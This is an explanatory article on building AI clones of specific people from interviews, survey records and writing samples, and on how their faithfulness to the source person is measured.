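# Behavioral cloning of specific individuals and the faithful replication of their flaws

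## What it means to clone a particular person's behavior

Behavioral cloning of a specific individual means building an AI system that answers, writes or decides as a real person would. The system is a *clone*, and the person it copies is the *source person*. Researchers and companies have built clones of chess players, authors, survey respondents and people who have died. Survey researchers usually call their clones *digital twins*, a term from engineering.

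Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built clones of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked scripted questions about the person's life and opinions and improvised follow-ups. In one published excerpt, an interviewee describes growing up in a rural town with more cows than people. The interviewee also recalls an untreated head injury that caused severe mood swings by eighth grade, a Pink Floyd album that helped, and a roundabout path from employee to part owner of a business.

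To turn such a transcript into a clone, the researchers pasted all of it (about 6,500 words of the participant's speech, on average) into the input of Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic. They instructed the model to answer "exactly as this person would" and added up to four multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American life and attitudes. They then compared the model's answers with the person's own. The researchers used the same model for all 1,052 people without retraining it, and changed only the transcript to switch from one person's clone to another's.

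### Fitting a policy to one person

The term behavioral cloning is older than these systems. It comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system picks up a task from recordings of someone doing it. The recordings consist of pairs: a situation *s* and the action *a* that the person took in it. For a driver, *s* might be the view of the road and *a* the angle of the steering wheel. For a survey respondent, *s* is a question and *a* is the answer. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Behavioral cloning fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right output attached. Given *n* pairs from one person, it looks for the parameters θ that make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible:

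$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The probability of the whole record is a product of many small numbers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle and has its maximum in the same place.

Suppose a chess player has reached the same position ten times, played the sound move seven times and blundered away a piece three times. If the clone gives the sound move probability *p*, the log-likelihood of the player's choices is 7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.7, where it is about −6.1. The formula doesn't measure move quality, so a better player's policy, with *p* = 0.9, scores lower, at about −7.6. A policy that never blunders scores minus infinity because it gives zero probability to moves the player made.

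Most of the literature calls the person in the recordings an "expert." Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher" because the recordings need not carry expert knowledge. In their example, researchers record themselves playing a game they may not play well. Gavenski and colleagues point out that this does no harm as long as success means resembling the teacher rather than solving the problem.

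With enough data the method does converge on the person, under one condition. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a known result: if the set Π of policies that the builder searches contains the person's true policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2 \leq \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of independently recorded sequences of behavior. The left-hand side, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how far the clone's distribution of sequences is from the person's, and is zero when the two are identical. The bound shrinks as *n* grows, regardless of sequence length.

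When no policy in the set matches the person exactly, as is surely normal for a human being, this guarantee no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when the best available policy is only slightly off, the fitted policy's error can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. A familiar example is a self-driving car that drifts off the road. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the human driver never was, and the next error is larger because the driver's recordings contain nothing for that position. A clone has the same problem in a long conversation, because each reply builds on its own earlier replies.

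An interview transcript contains few situation-action pairs in the strict sense. It mostly contains what people say about themselves, from which the model has to infer how they would act. So a clone like the survey respondent's is behavioral cloning more in its aim of reproducing one person's π(a|s) than in its method. The inference can also fall short. In the experiment behind *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 adults had a one-hour interview with a language model and then answered 25 dilemmas. Follow-up questions tailored to each person made it easier to recover their personality from the transcript but did not improve predictions of their decisions.

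### The language model underneath

A language model assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Training runs the model over large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the tokens that followed more probable. The model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Rohatgi and colleagues observe that training a model to predict the next token is a special case of behavioral cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. A freshly trained language model is therefore already an imitation, but of many writers at once rather than one person.

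A *prompt* is the text someone gives the model at the time of use. It steers the output without changing the parameters; the interview transcript was part of a prompt. *Fine-tuning* changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as one person's emails and essays. It uses the same next-token objective as the original training, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. *Post-training* is the later training a company uses to turn a text predictor into a helpful, harmless assistant.

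A clone's *base model* is the general model the builder starts from, before adding anything about the source person. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which had already been through post-training. This kind of clone starts with a model that imitates a great deal of writing and has been reshaped to fit a company's idea of a good assistant, then adds a transcript of a few thousand words about one person's life. The base model determines how the clone behaves where the transcript has no relevant information, and its influence is not neutral. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites benchmark results in which post-training made models from several families behave less like people.

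### Personas, characters, deepfakes and emulations

A *demographic persona* is a language model given only a few demographic facts about a person. Park and colleagues used one for comparison. A typical prompt described a 50-year-old white man who was conservative and a strong Republican. Many men fit that description, and the model will treat them all alike. These personas matched participants' real answers on 60.4% of the General Social Survey questions, while giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%. Clones built from interviews matched 69.4%.

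For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also tested whether each persona's answers were closer to the person's or to those of a generic model with no information about that person. The personas agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Clones that drew on both an interview and survey answers instead agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic model (64%).

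A model intended to clone one real person can still perform like a persona. Participants also wrote a short paragraph about themselves, as they might for a stranger, and models given only this paragraph scored 59.7%.

Unlike a role-played fictional character, a clone has a source person whose own answers could prove it wrong. A chatbot playing Sherlock Holmes can contradict the stories, but there is no real Holmes to settle questions the stories leave open. People can ask a source person while that person is alive. After the person's death, there may still be a fact about what they would have said, but nobody can find it out any longer. The same mechanism may produce both the clone and the fictional character. Some researchers describe everything a language model does in conversation as role play, and on that view a clone is a role that can be checked against a real person.

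*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model, which is close to a clone in the present sense, as one that targets a specific individual and generates new behavior in response to other people or new surroundings. A *deepfake* reproduces a face or a voice, mostly in a fixed, precomputed performance. A faked video of a politician can reproduce the face accurately while someone else writes the words. A chess clone has no face, but it is still a clone because it chooses moves in positions its source person never saw. The paper treats this difference as one of degree, and a company can sell a clone that also has a copied voice.

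*Brain emulation* is a proposal to copy the mechanism that produces a person's behavior, by recording the structure of their brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. A clone copies the behavior itself, by whatever means the model has. An accurate emulation of a forgetful person would be forgetful because it would contain whatever makes the person forget, but a clone will be forgetful only if the forgetting shows up in the data or the model can infer it from something else that does.

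### Why "twin" promises too much

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace the term "digital twin" to aerospace engineering and NASA, which in 2010 defined digital twins as highly realistic simulations that mirror an air vehicle through its whole life. An engineering twin requires a virtual model of a physical system and a continuous stream of data that keeps the model current. By this standard, a dashboard display that updates from a car's sensors is a twin, but even an exact static three-dimensional model of the car is not. Engineers can also measure how closely the twin matches the system, since temperature and stress are quantities. The survey respondent's clone has only a transcript of one conversation, with no continuous data to update it.

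Annoni and colleagues then distinguish three readings of the metaphor as applied to a person. On a *behaviorist* reading, the clone only has to produce output recognizable as something the person would say. On a *representational* reading, it must also have access to the facts and memories that make up the person's life, and be able to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. On a *phenomenal* reading, it must also have inner experience like the person's own. They argue that current systems fail on all three readings.

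The phenomenal requirement matters least here. Annoni and colleagues hold that language models are almost certainly not conscious, but a clone doesn't need to be conscious to fill in questionnaires. The representational objection is more serious. They imagine a clone of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly predicts that Parfit enjoyed taking photographs, because many people of his background enjoy it. The prediction should come from Parfit's own history, perhaps many trips spent photographing Venice. A clone that relies on what is common among similar people will fail where the person differs from them, and counting its correct answers may not reveal this flaw.

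The argument against the behaviorist reading relies partly on a test with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to a model fine-tuned on his writing, and both experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell the two apart. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the study, published in 2024, covered one philosopher and one model, and language models have improved a great deal since. The other reasons don't depend on a particular model: records of a life are sparse, models invent details, and people change while a trained model stays the same. New data can partly fix the last problem, but the builder still has to choose which version of the person to clone. Faithful clones of the same woman at 30 and at 60 might disagree about nearly everything.

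Researchers disagree about which way the term "twin" misleads. Voinea and colleagues, whom Annoni and colleagues criticize, think it is too weak a term, because a twin is a separate individual who resembles you, while these systems are meant to replicate you. Survey researchers tend to mean something modest by it. Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that every digital twin is a lossy representation and ask only that it be close enough to be useful. That usage probably does little harm among specialists, but grieving families, or relatives who must decide on treatment for an unconscious patient, are much more likely to take the word literally.

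### The trouble with faults

Kinzinger and Hartmann want a useful clone to reproduce a person's knowledge, opinions and "characteristic gaps," including the departures from rational choice that behavioral economists have documented. The likelihood objective also rewards this. A perfect copy therefore includes the person's faults, and a version that corrects them is no longer a copy. A poor copy may also add faults that the person never had.

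McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online course that offers students clones of its teaching assistants. One clone is highly accurate and also rude to students, and they ask whether the rudeness should count against the real assistant. They also imagine someone whose email clone is secretly more polite than its owner, and this politeness may deceive the people who receive the emails.

A clone can introduce errors by knowing more and reasoning more correctly than its source person, a tendency called *hyper-rationality*. Park and colleagues observed one form of this when they had participants play five economic games for real money. In one game, a player divides $5 with another participant who has no say. Keeping everything earns the most, but a clone that does so is wrong if its source person would have shared. Across the five games, the clones' average choices were closer to the earnings-maximizing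 option than people's were. Adding interviews and survey answers did not reduce this distortion, although it roughly halved the seven others that the researchers measured.

A person's own faults can be of several kinds. A *slip* is an error that the person would not reliably repeat, such as a typing mistake. A *systematic error* is one that the person predictably makes in the same kind of situation, such as underestimating how long a job will take. *Ignorance* is a lack of knowledge, which a faithful clone would have to share. A *harmful attitude* is a lasting disposition, such as prejudice or hostility, that hurts other people when the person acts on it.

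The likelihood objective treats every kind of error simply as a recorded action. If a player blunders in three of ten games, the blunders could be slips, or they could come from a blind spot for a certain pattern. If the record describes only the position on the board, the fitted policy gives the blunder the same probability, 0.3, in either case. The objective also doesn't determine which faults are worth keeping. Someone preparing to play the source person in a tournament wants the clone to blunder exactly where that person does. A hospital with a clone of its best diagnostician would rather have the mistakes removed, but then it should stop presenting the results as what that doctor would have said.

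## How a clone of one person is built

A builder can put information about a person in the prompt, which the model reads again for every question, or train it into the model's parameters beforehand. Most clones use the prompt, which requires no training. Training the information into the parameters keeps prompts short, but it takes more data than is available for most people. Some newer methods combine the two.

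### An interview in the prompt

For their two-hour interviews, Park and colleagues shortened a script from the American Voices Project, a study that collects Americans' life stories. They wanted a script by outsiders so that they couldn't tailor it, even unintentionally, to the surveys they would later predict. The shortened script has 99 questions, each with a time limit. The AI interviewer reads a question aloud, and after each reply a language model either moves on or writes a follow-up. If someone mentions growing up in New Hampshire and loving the nature there, the interviewer might ask about favorite trails. If someone says they are a dentist, it goes to the next question. Each interview had about 82 follow-ups. Language models handle very long conversations poorly, so the interviewer works from short running notes about the participant and the last 5,000 characters of the transcript.

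The researchers send the clone's whole transcript with every batch of up to four survey questions, and the model must return one of the listed options for each question. Unlike the current version of the study, an earlier version from 2024 included expert-style reflections on the participant and step-by-step reasoning. It also used an older model, GPT-4o.

The model can find the answers to some survey questions in the participant's interview. Park and colleagues checked the interviews of 200 participants for these answers. Participants had stated the answer outright for about one question in ten and had given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. For the remaining half, the model must rely on what it has learned about people in general.

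Much of the interview is unnecessary for this purpose. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of the transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the improvement over demographic personas. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removes the person's own way of speaking, gave 68.7%. Wording therefore matters little for multiple-choice questions, though it presumably matters a lot more for a clone that has to write someone's emails.

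An interview is also expensive (participants received $60 for it and the first round of surveys), and it helps only with the topics it covers. Park and colleagues note that an interview about fashion would do little to predict someone's exercise habits.

### A record of survey answers

In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published Twin-2K-500, the largest open dataset made for this purpose. In early 2025 they surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The more than 500 questions include 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences, along with classic experiments on biased judgment and a pricing study in which people decide whether to buy 40 products at given prices. The fourth wave repeated the experiments and the pricing study so that researchers can compare a clone's errors with people's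 inconsistency.

The researchers split each person's answers into three files. The first contains the answers used to build the clone, the second contains the answers the clone must predict, and the third contains the person's answers to questions repeated in the fourth wave. A program then converts the first file to plain text, listing each question with its options and the person's choice, and puts that text in the prompt.

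Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen versions of this procedure, and the choice of version made little difference. The eleven listed in their article had accuracies between 67.9% and 71.9%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. With the same model, accuracy was 71.7% with plain text, 70.1% with a summary, and 70.4% with plain text and explicit reasoning. The least accurate version gave the model both a summary and the full record in a structured data format.

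A survey record shows what a person chose but usually not why, and it covers only what the questionnaire asked. In Park and colleagues' data, interviews predicted answers about background, work and religion better than surveys did, while surveys were better for attitudes. Using both improved predictions by about three percentage points over either alone.

Records also go out of date. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) built clones from health surveys of more than 8,500 people and included a procedure for updating them. The prompt has separate layers for demographics, behavior and psychology, and new statements from the person change the relevant layer. If someone who had denied smoking later mentions an occasional cigarette, the newer statement takes priority and the older one stays in the prompt, marked as possibly outdated. This makes the clone closer to an engineer's digital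 twin than one built from a fixed transcript. However, the templates that turn the survey data into text also interpret it. For example, a high anxiety score may become a sentence about worrying over medical procedures, which the person may never have said.

When a record is too long for the prompt, the builder can use *retrieval*. A program searches the record for the entries most similar to the current question and gives the model only those. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests retrieval, among other designs, on members of a long-running survey panel.

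### The German panel experiment

Companies and survey institutes already hold years of answers collected for other purposes. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether such data are good enough for building clones, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned the same households since 1984. They built the clones from answers to 38 demographic questions and 728 others in the 2023 wave, and held back 183 questions to test the clones. They cloned 500 people using Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, three freely available models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

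For each of the three models, they varied the amount of data in five steps, from demographics alone to the full data. They presented the data either as a written summary or as a raw dialog of questions and answers, and had the model either answer directly or reason first. This gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations and over 2.1 million answers. The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so a clone that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 0.83. A correlation measures whether the clones' answers to each question rank people in the right order.

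| Change | Accuracy | Correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions instead of demographics only | +5.2 points on average | +0.22 on average | A much longer prompt |
| Raw dialog instead of summary | +0.8 (Qwen), +6.2 (Gemma), +7.2 (Ministral) | Changes of 0.03 or less | 2.8 times as many tokens with all questions |
| Reasoning before answering | Changes of 2 points or less | +0.07 (Qwen), +0.04 (Gemma), −0.02 (Ministral) | 3 to 21 times slower |

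Most of the benefit of more data came from the middle of the range. The last quarter of the questions raised the average correlation by less than 0.01. Kinzinger and Hartmann had started with the questions whose answers varied most, expecting these to best distinguish people, but adding questions in random order worked just as well.

Qwen scored 65 to 66% with no information about the person, and 76.2% with the full dialog and no reasoning. Many questions have an answer that most people give, and a model can guess it. Going from demographics to the full record added only 2.2 points on the third of questions where such guessing worked best, but 8.6 points on the hardest third.

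Kinzinger and Hartmann attribute the advantage of raw dialog to the detail that a summary loses. For example, one woman chose the lowest point on a six-point scale, "does not apply at all," for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary records only that she does not get annoyed. But lost detail can't be the main explanation, because dialog helped almost as much when the models had only the 38 demographic facts. Without reasoning, Ministral did 7.4 points better with dialog than with a summary of those facts, and 9.8 points better when it had everything. For Gemma, the gains were 4.3 and 4.8 points. Perhaps a dialog helps mainly by showing the model what an answer to this survey looks like. That would also fit the two American studies, which used stronger models and lost much less by using summaries.

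### Posts, interviews and public records

Many people who might be cloned will never sit for a two-hour interview, but the traces they have left elsewhere can be turned into a written description. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) covers methods that prompt a model to infer personality traits from social media posts, often tested on a collection of about 17 million Reddit comments. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) starts from a person's survey answers about privacy and uses a program to search for a good description, generating five candidates in each of three rounds. A model given either these descriptions or the raw answers predicted new answers better than a model given no personal information. A description is short and easy to check, but the clone can't recover anything the description leaves out.

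The alternative is to give the model the person's original words. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected more than 23,000 published interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours per person, and split them into questions and answers. They built each clone from the oldest 80% of the person's interviews and tested it on the newest 20%. For the main comparison, they used GPT-4.1 as the base model and selected 100 people with especially long records.

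One study compared several prompts for building a clone. The simplest gave only the person's name. Others added a shorter or longer Wikipedia excerpt, a block of 100 to 1,000 earlier exchanges in date order, or the 100 exchanges most similar to the current question. Three other language models judged the results. According to one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 19.9% of the answers from the name-only clones contradicted known facts about the person. The rate fell only to 18.6% with the longer Wikipedia excerpt, but to 14.9% with the 100 most similar exchanges and 12.4% with 1,000 exchanges in date order.

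A long block of old interviews was better for some things, but all three judges rated clones given the 100 most similar exchanges as closer to the person's personality than clones given 1,000 exchanges in order. The difference ranged from about 3 to 14 points. Choosing exchanges by similarity also worked better than choosing 100 at random.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, at least for ordinary people. The name-only clones correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about the person's life and views, compared with 89.3% for the best clones. GPT-4.1's training data evidently contained a great deal about these celebrities, and it would contain nothing comparable about a private citizen. When Li and colleagues extended three of the methods to all 1,000 figures, most of whom had far fewer recorded exchanges, contradictions became 27 to 40% more common. People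 also perform for an audience in published interviews, so a clone built from them may copy someone's public persona better than how they are in private.

### Fine-tuning on one person

A builder can also fine-tune the model on the person's text or decisions, and the prompt can then contain only the question. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) does this with GPT-4o and the books of 30 living authors. Each training example pairs an excerpt with a description of its content, so the model is trained to turn a description into that author's prose.

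Few people have written books to train a model on. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tests how well models imitate 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. It avoids fine-tuning because typical users supply too few samples and keeping a separate model for each of them is expensive. Chess players are an exception to this shortage of samples, since a regular online player leaves a record of thousands of games.

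The error bound in the previous section is proportional to log |Π| / *n*. For parameters stored at a fixed precision, log |Π| grows in proportion to the number of parameters that training can change. A language model has billions of parameters and one person offers few recordings, so the bound is large. Real models often do much better than this worst-case bound, but it still points to a remedy for small samples, which is to let training change fewer parameters.

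A common way to fine-tune a model is LoRA, which keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an *adapter*. Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of their 100 public figures, using about 1,375 exchanges per person and the small model Qwen3-8B. They compared these adapters with the same model without one, given 100 exchanges in its prompt. The adapters raised the personality score from 74.8% to 77.8%, but they also raised contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6% and made the content of the answers less like the person's real answers.

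The adapters raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 75.4% to 79.0%, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. The tuned models seem to have learned some facts well enough to recognize them in a list, but they still made things up when they had to answer freely. A larger model might retain more. Training one shared adapter on all 1,000 people produced the highest rate of contradictions, 18.2%.

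A few examples in the prompt may be enough to imitate a person's style. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 20 excerpts per author in which imitation was best with five. More interviews can still help with facts, because each one can contain facts that the earlier ones didn't.

### A small vector for each person

A builder can reduce the adjustable values much further, to a short list of numbers for each person. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) uses 128. All the clones share one unchanged language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and one translator network, which turns a person's 128 numbers into 24 vectors in the format the model uses internally for tokens. These vectors go in front of the prompt and act like an instruction, but people can't read them.

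To learn the numbers, Cho and Cheong use between 8 and 64 pieces of a person's writing, mostly online posts. For a new person *i* with texts *X*ᵢ, they look for the vector *z* that makes those texts most probable:

$$z_i^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \; -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_i}\left[\log p(x \mid t, z)\right] + \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$$

Here *t* is the prompt, and the last term keeps the numbers from growing too large. The likelihood objective is the same as in ordinary behavioral cloning, but the search covers 128 numbers instead of the model's billions of parameters. A second network estimates a starting point from the person's posts, and 60 small corrections then improve it in about 30 seconds.

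The shared translator has to be trained beforehand on thousands of other people. It could learn one generic instruction that suits everybody, so Cho and Cheong added a penalty whenever a person's own vector did not explain that person's texts clearly better than someone else's vector did.

Researchers tested the method on people outside the training set by asking the model everyday questions, such as what it does in the first ten minutes at a party full of strangers. A separate program, trained only on human writing, then estimated personality from the answers. On the four Myers-Briggs scales (such as introvert or extravert), the program correctly ranked a random pair of people from opposite ends 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 58% when the model had a prompt summarizing ten of the person's posts instead of the person's vector. With a different person's vector,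 the result was no better than chance.

On the Big Five traits, which have better support in psychology, the signal was weak for every method tested, with correlations below 0.21. Cho and Cheong also acknowledge that the scoring program may be responding partly to topic or vocabulary. So the vector clearly carries some information about the individual, but the test covers only a few broad traits, not whether the model answers as the person would. It also seems unlikely that 128 numbers could hold much of a biography, so a builder who needs the clone to know where the person went to school would still have to put that in the prompt.

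### Training on many people first

The last method trains the model on other people's data so that it can better predict a new person's answers from that person's own data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and survey answers, together with their responses to the questions it would later have to predict. They then tested it on new participants, whose interviews and survey answers were included in the prompt. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey was 75.2%, compared with 69.0% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was also more accurate than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 72.8% with the same kind of information but no fine-tuning for the task.

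Most of the gain must come from learning which details in a self-report go with which answers, rather than from learning the most popular answer to each question. A version trained and tested with only demographic facts had the same chance to learn the popular answers, but it reached just 62.2%.

That knowledge may not transfer to new questions. Park and colleagues' tuned model was trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the test questions. An older statistical method based on decision trees, trained on the same kind of data, scored 72.6% without a language model. In the economic games, the tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. A builder who wants to know how someone would respond to a new product or dilemma has no answers from other people to train on.

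Broader training data may help. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that its developers fine-tuned on about 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Fine-tuning improved its predictions for new participants and its performance on tasks outside the training data. Another project trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. In studies the models had not seen, they matched the overall spread of human answers 12 to 13% better than GPT-4o. However, a model can match the spread of a group's answers and still predict the wrong answers for individuals.

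Training on human answers may work partly because it undoes some of the effects of post-training. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many reported failures of simulated people come from asking an assistant to play a role. A model that has not been through post-training still reflects the variety of the people who wrote its training text, and in Kang's experiments such models predicted human conversation better than assistants did. Kang's simulated people were invented, with life stories written by the models, so the results are less direct evidence about clones of real people. A model without post-training is also harder to use because it continues a text instead of following instructions, so the builder has to set the task up as a document, such as an interview that breaks off where the person is about to answer.

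## How faithfulness to a person is measured

Researchers test a clone by asking it questions that the source person has already answered, after making sure that those answers were not in the data used to build it. They then score how closely the clone's answers match the person's. The usual measures can give a high score even when the clone has no information about the person.

For example, Ana, Ben and Carla each rate their satisfaction with work and their trust in the news from 0 to 100. Their answers are 80, 70 and 60 for work, and 30, 20 and 40 for news. The *item mean*, the average human answer to one question, is 70 for work and 30 for news.

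One way to predict these answers is to guess 70 for work and 30 for news for everyone. Another is to build a clone of each of the three people. Suppose the clones answer 85, 75 and 65 for work and 20, 10 and 30 for news. They rank the three people perfectly on both questions, but their answers are all 5 points too high for work and 10 points too low for news.

### Measures of accuracy

*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of questions on which the clone chooses the same option as the person. It is the natural measure when the options have no order, as with religion or marital status, but it gives no credit for near misses when they do. The three clones score 0 out of 6, while the item means happen to match the person's answer twice, for Ben on work and Ana on news.

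Exact-match accuracy also depends on the number of options and how many people choose the most common answer. Random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right on average. In tests on a Dutch survey panel, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that questions with few options were easier for clones. On Park and colleagues' 150 questions from the General Social Survey, random guessing scored 35%, and always choosing the most common answer scored about 59%. A clone's 60% accuracy on those questions would therefore be almost no evidence that it captures anything specific to the individual.

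*Range-based accuracy* is the partial-credit score that Kinzinger and Hartmann used for the German panel. It is one minus the average miss, divided by the length of the scale:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum |\hat{y} - y|}{\text{range}}$$

Here *y* is the person's answer, *ŷ* is the clone's, and *N* is the number of answers compared. In the example, the clones rank everyone correctly but miss by 7.5 points on average, so they score 92.5 out of 100. The item means miss by 6.7 points and score higher, at 93.3, even though they contain no information about any particular person.

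High scores on range-based accuracy are easy to get. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, random answers score 67 on average and always choosing the midpoint scores 75. If everyone answers between 40 and 60, a constant prediction of 50 scores at least 90. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in a "mega-study" of 19 new studies, in which participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and their clones answered the same questions. Random answers scored 62.9 in the mega-study.

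*Normalized accuracy* divides a clone's accuracy by the source person's *test-retest agreement*, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again some weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the clone matches 72%, its normalized accuracy is 0.9. The reason for dividing is sound, since no clone can be expected to predict answers that the person gives almost at random. (Some papers use the same name for range-based accuracy, so their figures aren't comparable.)

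Dividing a clone's accuracy by people's retest accuracy raises its score, but it also raises the score of a prediction that ignores the person. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reconstructed the accuracy test for the original Twin-2K-500 clones. The clones reached 89.0% of people's retest accuracy, while predicting that each person would give the other participants' average answer reached 92.6%.

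Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone chooses option A with probability 0.8 and option B with probability 0.2 each time they are asked. Their answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A clone that always chooses A matches them 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18. The clone predicts the person's answers better than their own earlier answer does because it leaves out their inconsistency, which a fully faithful clone would reproduce.

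### Correlations and spreads

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposite) to 1 (perfectly in step). Researchers use two kinds of correlation to evaluate clones, and they can give very different results for the same predictions.

The *correlation across questions within a person* compares one person's answers to many questions with the clone's answers to the same questions. It is convenient because it requires only one clone. But nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, so simply predicting the average answer to each question can also produce a positive correlation. For 1,567 participants in the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.35 between clone and person. The average answers of the other participants had a higher correlation with the person's answers, at 0.42.

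This correlation is also unaffected by the overall level of the answers. A clone that answers 5, 4 and 3 for someone who answered 3, 2 and 1 gets a perfect score. Park and colleagues split the error in their clones' personality scores into three parts: the average level of the five traits, the spread between high and low traits, and the pattern of which traits are high. Clones built from interviews and from surveys matched the pattern about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. The interview clones had a larger average error (0.57 against 0.49 on a five-point scale) because they misjudged people's levels more and exaggerated the differences between their traits.

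The *correlation across people within a question* compares many people's answers to a single question with their clones' answers. It is high if the clones of people who gave high answers also give high answers. Predicting the average answer to each question earns no credit, because that prediction is the same for everyone. Peng and colleagues use this correlation, and they point out that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, which reported much higher values, had used the correlation within a person.

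A correlation across people can be high even when the answers have a constant bias, as the three clones' answers do. It can also come from information about groups. If Democrats and Republicans answer a question differently, a model given only each person's party will get a positive correlation. Measuring the correlation also requires many source people. For a single clone of a dead novelist, the closest substitute is to subtract each question's mean answer from both the novelist's answer and the clone's, then correlate the remainders across questions. Other people have to answer the same questions to supply those means.

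The *ratio of spreads* is the standard deviation of the clones' answers to a question divided by that of the people's answers. A ratio below 1 means that the clones' answers vary less than those of the people they copy. The ratio doesn't depend on which clone belongs to which person, so it would stay the same if Ana were matched with Ben's clone, Ben with Carla's and Carla with Ana's.

| Measure | Item means for everyone | Clones | Clones assigned to the wrong people |
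|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Range-based accuracy | 93.3 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| Correlation across questions, each person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation across people, each question | Undefined | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ratio of spreads | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(With only two questions, the correlation within a person can only be 1 or −1, so the example exaggerates how little it distinguishes.)

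A ratio below 1 isn't always a fault. If 60% of the variation in people's answers is stable and the rest is random, a perfect prediction of the stable part has a ratio of √0.6, or about 0.77. To reach 1, a clone has to add random variation, which lowers its accuracy. A builder therefore has to decide whether the clone should give its best guess about the person or behave as variably as the person does.

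### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from each answer before scoring, which leaves the person's *deviation*. Ana's deviations are +10 for work and 0 for news, Ben's are 0 and −10, and Carla's are −10 and +10. Their *de-meaned R²* is the squared correlation between people's deviations and the clones' deviations, pooled over all people and questions. It is 0 when the two are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

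They also subtract the human item mean from the clones' answers, which lowers a clone's score for bias unrelated to the individual. The three clones in the example get a de-meaned R² of only 0.54, but would get 1 if they instead subtracted the average clone answer to each question. The choice matters less in the real data, where it changes the mega-study's result from 4.4% to 5.7%.

Each deviation has two parts. The *person signal* is a person's average deviation across questions: +5 for Ana, −5 for Ben and 0 for Carla. The *person-by-item signal* is the rest, which is specific to the question. Ana's 80 for work is 70 + 5 + 5, and her 30 for news is 30 + 5 − 5. Carla's answers are 70 + 0 − 10 and 30 + 0 + 10, so her deviations are entirely person-by-item signal.

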